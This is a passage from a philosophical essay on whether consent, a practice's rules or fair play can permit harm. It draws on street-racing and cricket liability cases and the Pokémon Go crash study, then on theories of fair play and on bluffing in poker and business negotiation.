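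The court also explained why Britch's willingness did not protect the other two. It assumed that his voluntary act would have defeated a civil claim on his behalf. But this was a prosecution, and the state had its own interest in preventing his death from reckless conduct, even when some of the recklessness was his. One can therefore accept his friends' convictions while thinking that he had no complaint against them. Civil courts can be strict with willing players. In the Oregon case *Nikkila v. Niemi* (1967), in which a young racer sued over a race, the court remarked that fear of being thought "chicken" was rarely, if ever, an excuse for taking part.

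American courts are divided over whether a surviving street racer is criminally responsible for the death of a fellow racer. Courts in Pennsylvania, Georgia and Ohio have sided with those in Oregon and Florida against holding the survivor responsible, while courts in Iowa, Arizona and Washington have sided with Maryland's in allowing it. A New York appeals court joined the second group in *People v. Hart* (2004). Kevin Hart was racing Michael Vasipolli down a suburban street when Vasipolli crossed into oncoming traffic and hit a car driven by Glen Jacofsky. Vasipolli and Jacofsky died, and Jacofsky's wife was injured. The court upheld Hart's manslaughter convictions for both deaths, though in Florida he might well have been guilty only of Jacofsky's.

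Courts are not divided in this way about people like Jacofsky. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts saw "no difficulty" in holding both drivers liable when a race kills a third person. The Oregon appeal judges traced the principle back to *Regina v Swindall* (1846), an English case in which two men raced horse-drawn carts, one of them ran somebody over, and both were held guilty. Some racers have escaped conviction for an outsider's death, but the Oregon judges thought this was because prosecutors had failed to prove the causal link.

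An agreement to race can even make a racer's legal position worse. It may give each driver a defence if the other dies, but it also makes each an accomplice to the other's driving. Hart's car never touched Jacofsky's, but Hart was guilty of the death because he had joined Vasipolli in the race.

### What a spectator accepts

The Maryland court called Young and Carter bystanders, but Young had come to watch. Carter was a passenger on a motorcycle that someone had waved off the road before the race started, so he may only have been trying to get past. Goldring argued in his defence that the onlookers, like the racers, had not thought they were recklessly disregarding their own lives. The court was not persuaded, and contrasted the road with the track the men had used earlier that day, where a concrete barrier and a fence protected spectators.

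If people who watch a race accept its dangers, Young's death may look more like Hall's than like Jacofsky's. Gatehouse Law's *Heads up! Liability for injuries caused to spectators at sporting events* (2025) surveys British cases on what spectators accept. In *Hall v Brooklands Auto Racing Club* (1933), a car flew off a racetrack and killed two people standing at the railings. The court held that the owners had to take reasonable care, but did not have to protect spectators from dangers that were part of the entertainment and that any reasonable spectator would foresee. The Court of Appeal later applied the same rule to a child hit in the eye by a puck at an ice hockey match.

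The imaginary photographer at Red and Blue's fight has a real counterpart in *Wooldridge v Sumner* (1963), in which a photographer was run down by a horse at the edge of a show arena and lost his claim. Lord Justice Diplock said that spectators take the risk of what competitors do in the course of the game and for its purposes, including misjudgments and lapses of skill, unless the conduct shows a reckless disregard for the spectators' safety. A tennis spectator therefore takes the risk that a player's racket will slip into the crowd during a point, but not that the player will throw it there in a temper.

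Diplock's exception probably covers Young. Goldring and Hall drove at more than 100 mph, in lanes about ten feet wide, past unprotected people. It is less clear that the exception covers an adult who knew all this and came to see the recklessness. Such a spectator may have little complaint against the racers, although the state could still prosecute them, as it did in the roulette case. Young was thirteen, so it is doubtful that he could have accepted a risk of death even if he understood it.

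In the Scottish case *Gillon v Chief Constable of Strathclyde Police* (1997), a police officer working at a football match was standing beside the pitch with her back to the game when a player ran into her. She sued her employer and the football club, and lost. The court thought such an injury was foreseeable but so unlikely that nobody had to take precautions against it. That reasoning does not depend on her having accepted the risk, so it would also apply to someone who had never heard of the match.

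### Cricket balls and passers-by

The House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951) is the best-known case of this kind. On 9 August 1947 Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester, when a cricket ball hit her. A batsman had struck it nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. She sued the club's committee and members, but not the batsman. The club had played there since about 1864, and her road dated from 1910. Lord Porter, one of the five judges, thought the evidence showed that six balls had gone into the road in 38 years. Two members of more than thirty years said this hit was quite exceptional.

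Stone lost at trial, won in the Court of Appeal and lost again in the House of Lords. The judges accepted that the injury was foreseeable, though some summaries of the case say otherwise, because balls had left the ground before and one might do so again. They decided for the club because the chance of injuring anybody was so small that a reasonable person would be justified in taking no precautions against it. Six balls in 38 years is roughly one every six years. If, for illustration, one such ball in a hundred hit somebody, the club would injure a passer-by about once in 600 years.

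Lord Reid thought the case was near the borderline and said he would have decided for Stone if the risk had been anything more than extremely small. He thought a club that could not play on its ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. Lord Porter pointed out that a driver tries to avoid accidents, whereas a batsman would like to hit the ball out of the ground. But the batsman is trying to score runs, and he would score just as many if the road were empty.

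The risk in *Miller v Jackson* (1977) was greater than Reid's line allowed. Builders had put houses close to an established cricket ground, and balls repeatedly landed in the gardens or hit the houses. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane thought the risk to people and property so great that the club was negligent every time a ball came over the fence and did damage. The main difference from Stone's case was how often balls came over, since this club knew for certain that more were coming, whereas the Cheetham club could expect years to pass between them.

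In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), the High Court of Justice considered an injury on a path much closer to the game. A cricket ball hit Phoebe Lewis in the left eye as she walked through Battersea Park in London in August 2014. The path ran a few metres outside the boundary, about 30 metres from the nearer wicket. A lower court awarded her nearly £17,000 because the council had not warned walkers that people were playing beside the path with a hard ball.

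Mr Justice Stewart overturned the award. He reasoned that anyone on the path could see adults playing cricket and no reasonable person would assume they were using a soft ball, so a sign would have added nothing. He also thought it reasonably safe to let people use the path during matches, because an accident was unlikely. The pitch and the path had been side by side since at least 1897. A parks officer who had worked for the council since 1989 knew of no similar injury elsewhere in the borough.

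The evidence that the risk was small seems weaker here than in Stone's case. The council estimated that the park received at least ten million visits a year, but most visitors presumably never walked past a match. Stewart accepted that a lack of recorded injuries does not prove that there were none. Nothing stood between the batsmen and the path, whereas a ball had to clear a high fence to reach Stone. Stewart's decision therefore depends more on walkers being able to see the game and look out for the ball, and Lewis's friend did duck in time.

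People don't agree to be hit just because they can see a match being played. Gatehouse Law concludes that even "unwilling spectators" such as Lewis must take the risk of the game. That describes the result fairly, but Stewart's reasoning was about what precautions the council owed her. An obvious danger is smaller for most people because they can avoid it more easily, but it is no smaller for a blind walker or a baby in a pram, who have agreed to no more than Lewis did.

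### Crashes near PokéStops

Each of these cases concerns one ground and its neighbours. A game played by millions of people may do harm that is hard to see in any single accident. Faccio and McConnell (2020), in *Death by Pokémon GO*, looked for such harm from a phone game in which players move around real places to catch virtual creatures. Players restock at locations called PokéStops, many of them near roads, and a driver can do this in the few seconds it takes to pass one. Indiana, where the study took place, banned drivers from texting but not from playing games.

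Faccio and McConnell examined nearly 12,000 police accident reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, covering March 2015 to November 2016. Pokémon Go came out on 6 July 2016. They compared the change in crashes near PokéStops with the change elsewhere in the county, a method called difference-in-differences. If crashes rose from 10 to 14 near PokéStops and from 10 to 11 at similar places elsewhere, they would attribute three of the four additional crashes near PokéStops to the game, assuming that without it crashes would have risen by one in both groups.

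"Death by Pokémon GO" estimates that the game led to 136 extra crashes near PokéStops in Tippecanoe County, Indiana, in the 148 days after its release, or 48 percent of the county's total increase in crashes. It also estimates 33 extra injuries and two extra deaths.

The game might have caused crashes by bringing more traffic to PokéStops, even if nobody played at the wheel. In a working-paper version, which has slightly different figures, Faccio and McConnell tested this by comparing PokéStops with Gyms, where players fight virtual battles. A battle takes several minutes, so drivers can almost never complete one while passing. Crashes rose significantly more near PokéStops than near Gyms. The effect was also largest in July, when the game had the most players, and shrank as people stopped playing.

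This is good evidence that playing while driving caused crashes in this county. The figures for injuries and deaths are less certain, because the increase in injuries in the working paper narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and two deaths are very few to draw conclusions from. Faccio and McConnell also do not separate players from other people among those hurt, so their figures do not show how many outsiders the game injured.

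A court hearing a case about one of these crashes could ask whether the driver took reasonable care, and a driver who was catching Pokémon probably did not. The game does not require anyone to play while driving, so these drivers cannot say, as the Cheetham club could, that they took all the care anyone could expect. But nobody can tell from a police report whether a crash was one of the 136. The total can be found only by comparing thousands of reports, and a court that hears one accident at a time may never see it.

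### Grounds other than consent

The Lords did not base their decision in *Bolton v Stone* on Stone's consent. Lord Reid said that in crowded modern conditions even the most careful person "cannot avoid creating some risks and accepting others". By "accepting" he can hardly have meant consenting, since nobody had asked Stone and she could avoid the risk only by staying off her own street. Lord Porter argued that if the law forbade every foreseeable risk to strangers, nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane.

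These reasons apply equally to a roofer who might drop a tile, so the cricketers' agreement to play one another gave them no special permission to endanger Stone. They had only the ordinary permission to create very small risks in the course of a lawful activity. That permission would not have allowed a batsman to aim at her, and it did not help the racers, because the risk they created was large.

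Lunney, in *Six and out?*, gives more weight to cricket itself. The club had no liability insurance, which was unusual for a defendant in such a case, and Lunney thinks the Lords gave priority to the importance of playing cricket. If he is right, the law may have tolerated a risk from cricketers that it would not have tolerated from people with a less respectable hobby. Lord Reid's remark about dangerous grounds suggests otherwise, since he would have stopped cricket on such grounds however much people valued it. But a judge who loves cricket may be more willing to call its risks extremely small.

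Even if the club was allowed to create the risk, it might still have owed Stone something once the ball hit her. Lord Radcliffe saw nothing unfair in requiring the club to compensate her. He decided against her because negligence law is concerned with blame, and he did not think the club was to blame. According to The New Oxford Companion to Law's *Bolton v Stone (1951)*, the club seems to have let her keep the damages the Court of Appeal had awarded.

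## Whether rules or fairness can permit harm without consent

The batsman whose ball hit Bessie Stone broke no rule of cricket, and a hit like his earns six runs. People who act inside a practice often defend themselves by saying that the rules allow what they did, or that everyone in the practice has to put up with the same treatment. They may not mention consent. If either defence worked without consent, it might cover harm to people like Stone, who had agreed to nothing.

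### Acts that exist only inside a practice

The defence from rules owes much to John Rawls's essay "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). Rawls wanted to defend utilitarianism against the objection that it would have people break promises, or punish the innocent, whenever that had better results. He argued that justifying a practice is different from justifying an act within it. A utilitarian can ask whether the practice of promising does enough good to be worth having. But someone who has made a promise can't break it merely because breaking it would do slightly more good, since the practice does not allow that excuse.

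Rawls thought people miss this because they confuse two kinds of rule. Some rules only summarise experience. Suppose a man repeatedly decides not to tell dying people the truth about their illness, then makes this his rule. People could fall ill, ask questions and get answers before he had the rule, and he can set it aside when it seems to give the wrong result. Other rules define a practice and make certain acts possible. A man alone in a field can throw a ball, run or swing a bat, but he cannot strike out or steal a base, because those acts exist only in baseball. Rawls thought that if a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, the other players would take it as a joke.

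This leaves open why anyone should accept such rules. Bernard Suits, whose theory Nguyen and Zagal used to explain good competition, gave an answer for games in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game, in brief, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against doing so because without it there would be no golf. Blattberg argues similarly in *Taking Politics Seriously* that players are supposed to be entirely free to join a game or stay out, so when they join they impose its rules on themselves.

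The defence by redescription is strongest in cases like the stolen base. A runner who steals second base has taken nobody's property, so there is no theft to justify. A defender of poker can argue similarly that assertion is a practice in which speakers vouch for what they say, whereas a player who bets is making a move in a different practice and vouches for nothing. On this view, anyone who asks how poker can permit dishonesty has misunderstood what a bet is. Applbaum uses the phrase "There is no otherwise" to sum up this reply to his question of how a role could permit acts that would otherwise be wrong.

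### What is left without the game's vocabulary

Applbaum replies that the old description of an advocate's act remains true, and this applies to other practices too. A company that calls its act the nonperformance of a contract has still broken a promise. A bluff is a bet, and it is also an attempt to get somebody's money by making them believe something false.

One way to test a redescription is to leave out the practice's own terms and see what remains. In the stolen base, a man ran from one bag to another. In Ann's bluff, a woman tried to give a man a false belief about some cards, and he lost £500 as a result. In the knockout, one man hit another in the head until he lost consciousness. Redescription removes the whole complaint about the stolen base. It removes part of the complaint about the bluff, because it may show that Ann didn't lie, but it doesn't show that she didn't deceive.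 It removes none of the complaint about the knockout. A single act can give rise to both a complaint that redescription removes and one that it doesn't. A runner who slides into second base with his spikes raised may steal the base and cut open the fielder's leg.

A defender of poker might accept that a bluff is an attempt to deceive but argue that this does not matter morally. Perhaps deception is wrong mainly because it betrays trust, and poker players do not trust one another about their cards. This argument is better than redescription, but it depends on what the people at the table know and have accepted. It would not cover someone who wandered in and thought the players were telling the truth. And the way a scorer recorded the ball that hit Stone does not change the fact that a hard ball hit a woman in the street.

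Applbaum also denies that a good practice justifies every act it allows. An institution's designers allow certain acts, but its members perform them, and it can be wrong to do something that it is not wrong to allow. For example, a legislature may have good reason not to ban malicious gossip, but this does not make it right to spread it. This distinction is a difficulty for defences of the adversary system that appeal to its overall good.

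### Rules without moral content

Applbaum calls his view that a practice's rules have no necessary moral content "practice positivism". On this view, a role can without contradiction require a person to act badly in order to perform it well. Sanson, the Paris executioner, may have met the standards of his office equally well under the king and under the Revolution. Because those standards applied in the same way to every execution, they can't be used to determine which executions were just.

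Practice positivism implies that roles can go wrong in two ways. They can demand too little, as Applbaum fears may happen to doctors. New organisations for delivering medical care may create a role that resembles the doctor's but lacks some of the traditional duties to patients, and someone who takes that job may never acquire those duties. Roles can also appear to permit too much, which is the problem with Sanson.

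Red and Blue could not make it permissible to hit the photographer by agreeing to it. If rules created moral permissions by themselves, as the alternative to practice positivism holds, the two boxers could make it permissible by writing "boxers may hit photographers" into the rules of boxing. It is more plausible that this could be a genuine rule of some sport, but that nobody would be entitled to act on it.

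Rules still matter a great deal between willing players, because they settle what the players have agreed to. But if Suits and Blattberg are right that a game's rules bind a player because she accepted them, the defence from rules covers no more people than consent does. In Blattberg's view, that defence may not extend to politics even by analogy. Because he thinks games stand apart from the serious concerns of ordinary life, he finds it astounding that Rawls, in his later work, compared members of a just society to players who share the aim of a good and fair game.

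### From a duty to a permission

Fairness is more likely to apply to people who did not consent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the fair play principle in 1955 and called the source of the obligation "mutuality of restrictions". When people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, he argued, those who have kept to the rules have a right that others who benefited should do the same. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, discusses this alongside a fuller version that Rawls published in 1964. In Rawls's version, the scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and need nearly all of them to cooperate. Cooperating must require some sacrifice from each person, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without cooperating. A person who has accepted the benefits then owes it to the others to cooperate.

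In *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, Tosi (2018) describes a train system in which passengers are supposed to buy tickets from a machine but nobody checks. A passenger who boards without a ticket enjoys a service that the others' payments make possible, while refusing to follow the rule they follow. Fair play explains why he wrongs them even if the train would have run without his fare.

Philosophers normally use the principle this way, to show that someone has an obligation, but Applbaum uses it to show that someone has a permission. Suppose a game gives its players something they value, but can do so only if each of them is sometimes deceived. A player who has enjoyed the game while others put up with deception ought to put up with it in turn. If she demanded an exemption, she would be a free rider like the passenger without a ticket. She therefore has no claim against the player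 who deceives her, so that player may deceive her.

The last step needs some defence, because a player might have a duty to put up with a bluff without anyone having permission to bluff her. Similarly, a passenger may owe a fare, but the woman in the next seat may not take the money from his wallet. Tosi (2017), in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, suggests an answer, although his subject is the state. On his account, people who benefit from a scheme owe submission to its rules, which can give members liberties and powers as well as duties. If neighbours who share a well have a rule that Jones may assign emergency repairs, Jones can create new duties for them by assigning repairs fairly. By the same reasoning, if the rules of poker include a liberty to bluff, a player who owes submission to those rules has no claim against a bluff. The passenger's case is different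 because no railway rule gives other passengers a liberty to take the fare from him.

Applbaum develops necessary and sufficient conditions for a fair play permission, and asks whether various games in business, law and politics meet them. The conditions for a fair play obligation are a good guide to what any such permission would require. Tosi lists five. With small changes, they describe when one member of a practice may do something to another that would ordinarily wrong her:

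- The practice has rules that its members know and treat as binding, and these rules allow the act.
- The practice is reasonably just and shares its benefits and burdens fairly among its members.
- The person on the receiving end has voluntarily accepted benefits from the practice.
- Those benefits are worth the burden of submitting to the rules.
- The other members bear a cost by submitting to the same rules.

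Simmons rejects the requirement of justice. He thinks that members of a criminal conspiracy can owe one another their fair shares of the work just because each has made sacrifices from which the others benefit. Tosi replies that the same puzzle arises for consent. Philosophers disagree about whether a hired killer who takes the money and then refuses to kill has broken an obligation that was outweighed or never had one. Neither answer affects the victims' claims. Even if bank robbers have duties of fair play to one another, the bank has taken no benefit from the robbery and keeps all its claims.

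### A player who wants only the winnings

Suppose Nora joins a poker game and says before the first hand that she does not consent to anyone misleading her about their cards. The others laugh and deal her in. She wins £80, partly by bluffing. Then Owen bluffs her out of a £60 pot, and she complains that he had no right to.

Fair play gives Owen a more convincing answer than the claim that Nora consented by playing, since she had told everyone that she didn't consent. Some of her winnings came from people who put up with her bluffs, and she can't take those winnings and refuse to be bluffed herself. This is true even if the game could survive one player whom nobody was allowed to bluff. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood that preserves its water pressure by forbidding everyone to water their lawns in the evening, although the pressure would hold even if half of them did. A resident who waters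 his lawn while the others hold back still treats them unfairly.

Nora would have a slightly better case if she had never bluffed, but she would still have benefited from the practice of bluffing. When she bets heavily on a strong hand, other players call partly because she might be bluffing. If players bet heavily only on strong hands, opponents would learn to fold, and good cards would win very little. She also couldn't insist on paying the others £20 for an exemption. Tosi argues that a member of a scheme has to reciprocate by following its rules, just as a party to a contract has to do what the contract specifies and can't substitute something of equal value.

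The argument is weaker if Owen bluffs her on the first hand, before she has won anything. She may already have accepted the chance to win as a benefit, but poker does not create money. If six people each bring £100 to a casino table and the house takes £30 in fees, they leave with £570 between them, an average loss of £5. They cannot all expect to profit, so if the game benefits everyone, it must be because they enjoy it. A compulsive gambler who hates every minute and cannot stop may get no benefit worth the burden, and it is doubtful that he voluntarily accepts any benefit he does get.

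Boxing is a harder test. Suppose a boxer lands ten good punches and then retires on his stool before his opponent has landed any. The opponent has borne all the burdens and might say that fairness entitles him to ten punches in return. Nobody would accept this. Tosi's emphasis on rules explains why, since the rules of boxing let a fighter retire and his opponent must submit to that rule too. But a sport could have a rule that forbade retirement. A defender of fair play would then have to call the sport unjust or else permit its players to beat someone who was begging them to stop. Consent gives the same result more directly, because a boxer who retires has withdrawn it.

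Some burdens also contribute nothing to the benefits. Tosi discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which most passengers on a leaking lifeboat ask Bob for a plan. Bob tells everyone to bail out water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts and pay $50 to Sally, who helped to get him chosen. Huemer thinks fairness requires only the bailing. Tosi disagrees with this as a general principle, because people who can't agree on what works may need to commit themselves to one another's favourite rules. That is a reasonable defence of some pointless duties, but a poor reason to let the passengers whip someone who refused to whip himself. He could not leave the boat, so he hardly accepted its benefits voluntarily, and whipping him would not help keep anyone afloat.

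### Outsiders who benefit

Adversarial practices often benefit people who never joined them. If enjoying those benefits made someone a participant, the principle of fair play would cover many people who never consented. Robert Nozick attacked the principle on this ground in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a neighbourhood whose residents find a public address system and use it to entertain one another. They assign each adult one day a year to play records and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and have laughed at a few jokes. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you clearly had no duty to give up your day, especially if you would rather have had no broadcasts than spend a day running them. He concluded that a group cannot give people benefits and then demand something in return, however much people enjoy them.

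Simmons accepts this verdict but denies that it refutes the fair play principle. The resident is an "innocent bystander" around whom the others have built a scheme, and he has received its benefits without accepting them. Simmons holds that to accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the victim has benefited but has not accepted the benefit.

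The distinction is easiest to apply to benefits that people can avoid without much trouble, such as a show in a rented hall. Simmons calls these "readily available", and someone who goes to get them has normally accepted them. Other benefits, such as clean streets and police patrols, are "open", meaning that a person could avoid them only by considerably changing how she lives. People can accept open benefits too, but only if they know that a cooperative scheme provides them, do not regard them as forced on them, and think them worth what they must give in return.

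Simmons uses two characters to show how much this excludes. Willie lives in a neighbourhood where residents spend their weekends tending the gardens and common land. He enjoys the result but would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his free time. Many people would call him a free rider. Sam, a salesman, works in the same streets for forty hours a week and enjoys them just as much, but it would be ridiculous to ask him to do the weeding. Simmons argues that Willie is in the same position, because the neighbours made him a member by voting to include tenants and he did nothing to join.

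Critics of fair play also object that anyone who does enough to count as an insider has thereby consented, so fair play adds nothing to consent. Simmons replies with the example of Jones, who angrily refuses to support a plan for a neighbourhood well and then takes water from it every night. Jones has accepted benefits without consenting. Tosi thinks this example fails because the well has no rule that lets newcomers draw water in return for sharing the costs. Jones may have violated the owners' property rights, but not a duty of fair play. Tosi's train passenger makes Simmons's point better, because the railway does have such a rule and walking past the ticket machine is a very clear sign that the passenger does not agree to pay.

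Fair play therefore covers slightly more people than consent, because it can bind someone who refuses to agree to a scheme but takes its benefits. Tosi compares the two principles. Each needs a statement of what people owe, such as the terms of an agreement or the rules of a scheme, and something that commits a person to it, either a sign of consent or the acceptance of benefits. But he treats acceptance as a state of mind that need not show in behaviour, and thinks that merely receiving a benefit is sometimes enough. This would extend the principle to people who do nothing except feel glad about a practice whose rules they know. That may be tolerable when the burden is a small payment, but it is much less attractive when the burden is losing a claim not to be hurt, since a person could lose that protection without doing anything or having any chance to refuse.

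Bessie Stone might have liked watching cricket from an upstairs window. On Simmons's account, that would be an open benefit, so enjoying it would not have made her a participant. Suppose instead that a publican opens a pub beside the ground because thirsty spectators will come in after matches, and knows that balls sometimes break his roof tiles. He has gone out of his way to benefit, so it would be somewhat unfair of him to demand an end to the matches while keeping the trade they bring, and perhaps he should put up with a few broken tiles. But no rule of cricket requires people who sell beer to spectators to accept being hit on the head. And whatever the publican has accepted, he has accepted only for himself, so a ball that hits his daughter wrongs her just as much as it would if he had made no money from the match.

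### Accepting the rules of a society

Some philosophers think that people accept far more than they realise. Benbaji and Statman (2019), in *War by Agreement*, argue that people can waive rights by following the rules of their society. They start with a driver who meets a sudden danger and will die unless she swerves into the oncoming lane, which would kill another driver. Most people think she must not swerve. If she swerves anyway, the other driver may stay in his lane and let the crash kill her, at least if his only way to avoid it is to drive over a cliff. But if the two met in the Sahara, with no lanes or rules about who drives where, neither would have a better claim to either side, and each would be allowed to try to survive.

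The only difference is a convention about lanes, but it changes what the drivers may do to each other. Benbaji and Statman think the driver who swerved would have done something morally comparable to homicide, because the rules of the road had given the other driver a claim to his lane. They deny that the convention matters simply because people ought to obey the law, since in that case she would have done little worse than commit a traffic offence.

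Benbaji and Statman hold that rules have this effect only if people actually follow them, they are fair, and they benefit everyone they govern. They measure the benefit by what each person could expect beforehand. Suppose a driver's yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 with lane rules and 5 in 1,000 without them. The rules then benefit every driver in advance, including one who later dies because she has to stay in her lane. The fairness condition excludes bargains such as one in which slaves promise obedience and their masters promise not to beat them. Both sides might prefer this bargain to the alternative, but it would not bind the slaves, because the situation that made it attractive to them was grossly unjust.

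According to Benbaji and Statman, a driver, or even a passenger, waives rights by getting into a car, and allows others to put her at risk as long as they respect the rules of the road. She need not know every rule or endorse any of them, but she must be generally disposed to follow them as a member of her society. They compare getting into a car with a boxer's entry into the ring, which they regard as a more conscious waiver.

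This account gives rules more moral weight than Applbaum does, but it is consistent with practice positivism, because the moral force comes from people's acceptance of beneficial and fair rules. The disagreement is clearer over executioners. Benbaji and Statman hold that in a basically decent society, an executioner who has good reason to think a prisoner innocent violates no right the prisoner has against him. If the executioner knows the prisoner is innocent, he should refuse, but killing the prisoner would still not wrong him. Sanson could not have used this defence during the Terror if the revolutionary courts were as bad as their reputation. Even in a decent country, it is hard to believe that an innocent man has no complaint against the person who knowingly kills him. He may have expected to benefit from having courts and punishments, but it doesn't follow that he gave up his claim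 not to be killed for something he hadn't done.

Whether rules can permit harm without consent depends largely on how freely people accept them. Benbaji and Statman presume that acceptance is free if the rules are fair and benefit everyone. Simmons's distinction counts against this presumption. People are mostly born into their societies, and he sees little difference between "being 'dropped into'" a scheme and having others build one around you. A person may follow the rules of the road because she will be hurt if she doesn't. The presumption is more plausible for someone who chooses to drive than for someone who has to cross a busy road to get home.

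Even with the presumption, acceptance has limits. A baby has no disposition to follow traffic rules, so she cannot have waived anything by following them. People in a neighbouring country who breathe the traffic fumes but never use the roads have not joined the practice either. Those who have joined have accepted only the risks posed by people who follow the rules. Glen Jacofsky, who was killed by a street racer in New York, had presumably accepted the ordinary dangers of traffic, but not the danger of someone racing in the oncoming lane.

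Benbaji and Statman require that most members of "the relevant community" follow a rule, so it also matters who belongs to that community. If it consists only of players, a defender can easily show that nearly everyone accepts the rules of the game, but the waiver then covers only players. Albert Carr's comparison of business to poker faces the same difficulty when business affects people outside it. To reach outsiders, a defender of a practice would have to count them as members of the community and show that they follow its rules too. A motorist driving toward Velazquez and Alvarez during their race in Hialeah would have been following the rules of the road, not the rules of the race that both men had accepted.

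## Business competition: rivals, customers and neighbours

Albert Carr compared business to poker in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a 1968 essay in the *Harvard Business Review*. According to an outline of the essay, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, the comparison rested on three factual claims: business people routinely break the golden rule and hold back the truth, most of them see nothing wrong with this, and anyone who refuses is at a serious disadvantage. Carr concluded that these practices are legitimate as long as they are legal.

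Carr treated the law as the limit, so he was not defending fraud. He objected that critics of business apply the wrong standard. In poker, according to an extract in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, it is "right and proper to bluff a friend" out of the winnings from a good hand. Carr thought most bluffing in business deserved the same tolerance.

Some evidence supports the factual claims. *A Lie Is a Lie* (Sherwood, 2021) describes an experiment in which 96 business students played a vehicle manufacturer buying a component. They knew the component would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract much less attractive to the supplier. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 2 percent told the truth, 43 percent concealed it and 55 percent lied. The students may have lied more freely because no real supplier stood to lose anything. The results show only that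 people lie in negotiations, not that the people they lie to have accepted it.

### Players who cannot leave the table

Many people affected by business never agreed to treat it as a game. A poker player who dislikes bluffing can go home, but most people have to earn a living and buy things. Carr advised anyone who couldn't stand the pressure to leave business, which is hard advice to follow for someone who needs a job. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, makes the related objection that harms people risk voluntarily differ in kind from those they risk involuntarily.

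Daryl Koehn criticised the comparison between business and games in 1997. Sherwood cites Koehn to support the claim that some negotiators have not agreed to let others lie to them, and also the claim that negotiations affect people who take no part in them.

A defender of Carr could answer the first point by limiting the comparison to experienced business people dealing with one another. Sherwood replies that managers have to negotiate as part of their jobs, so taking part does not show that they consent. This seems too strict, because a professional boxer also has to fight to keep his job, and his consent still counts. But the limited comparison would not cover most of the people Carr's critics worry about, such as a teenager buying a first car.

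### Lying about the lowest acceptable price

Much of the later debate concerns lies about a negotiator's reservation price, the worst price he or she would accept, which is the lowest for a seller and the highest for a buyer. Sherwood imagines Zach, who is selling a new packaging machine to a regular customer named Abe. Nobody else has asked about the machine, and Zach's boss would almost give the first one away. Zach tells Abe that other customers are interested and that his boss forbids discounts, and they settle on 20 percent off.

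According to the argument from consent, Abe knows how negotiations work, so by negotiating with Zach he agrees that Zach may lie. Sherwood replies that if Abe had agreed to this, saying so openly would do no harm. But if Zach added that everything he had just said might be false, Abe would have no reason to listen. Zach lies because he hopes Abe will believe him, which makes little sense if both have agreed to ignore the truth.

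In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) uses a parlour game called Liar, Liar to argue that people can be deceived even when they have consented to it. Players score points by telling one another successful lies about their lives. They agree that some of what they hear will be false, but they don't know which parts.

Statements of this kind can also remain informative when some sellers lie, though less so than if all were honest. Suppose 50 out of 100 sellers have reached their lowest price and say so. The other 50 could go lower, but 25 of them claim they can't. A buyer who hears the claim should think it two-thirds likely to be true, because 50 of the 75 sellers who make it are honest. Before hearing it, the buyer could only have put the chance at one half.

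Sherwood's other objection, that many negotiators haven't consented, is more convincing, and Strudler accepts it. Someone who asks for a lift from a man who sometimes drives drunk has agreed to be driven, but not to his driving drunk. Similarly, a person can agree to bargain with a car dealer while hating the lies that come with it.

Strudler therefore defends some of these lies without relying on consent. He argues that a person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and imposing it on her is fair. In his example, Paolo joins a poker game after announcing, much as Nora did, that he does not consent to lies. Paolo knows what the others will do, and it would be unfair to make them change their game for him, so he can't complain when they lie.

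The fairness condition matters because people knowingly take some risks that others should have reduced. Strudler describes a factory worker, Ida, who disables a flimsy safety device and injures herself. If a better device was feasible, it would be unfair to make her bear the whole loss just because she knew of the danger.

Strudler thinks lies about reservation prices usually pass this test. If a negotiator reveals her limit first, the other side may take advantage of it and reveal nothing in return. If both are allowed to mislead each other, they have the same protection and can still work towards a price through offers and counter-offers. Strudler does not extend the defence to lies told to naive negotiators, who don't understand the risk, or to lies about what the buyer is getting.

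Strudler's main example is a taxi driver in Madrid who looked at his ten or so boxes and said there were too many to carry, hoping for a higher offer. Strudler believed him, paid what was on the meter and rented a car, and the driver left cursing. Strudler thinks the lie was a reasonable way to signal that the trip would be expensive. Sherwood thinks the story better illustrates how lies prevent deals that would suit everyone. If Abe would pay up to 90 percent of the list price and Zach would accept 75, any price in between would satisfy both. But if Zach insists on the full price, Abe says he can't go above 70, and each believes the other, they will see a 30-point gap and may give up. The driver's lie was also about what would fit in his car, so a negotiator who means to mislead only about price may soon be lying about something else.

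Strudler's defence works best for experienced dealers bargaining over something they could do without. Sherwood concedes something similar about tourists in a bazaar, who expect lies and don't need the souvenirs. The defence is much weaker when a family needs a car to get to work, because the family hardly takes the risk of being deceived voluntarily. It does not apply to people outside the negotiation, who have not exposed themselves to that risk.

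### Why a competitor may be ruined

Sherwood writes that business has no "closed circle". If Abe pays more for his machine, patients and taxpayers may eventually pay more for medicines. When a large employer bargains with its workers, the result can affect a whole town. The negotiators' consent therefore cannot justify everything that business does to people.

It doesn't follow that all these people have been wronged. If Zach had obtained the same price by honest bargaining, the patients would have paid just as much, and few people would say he had violated their rights. Who has a complaint depends on which losses people have a claim against.

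In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. He thought humanity was better off if this didn't deter people from pursuing their aims. Society therefore "admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared such losses. It should interfere only when someone succeeds by fraud, treachery or force.

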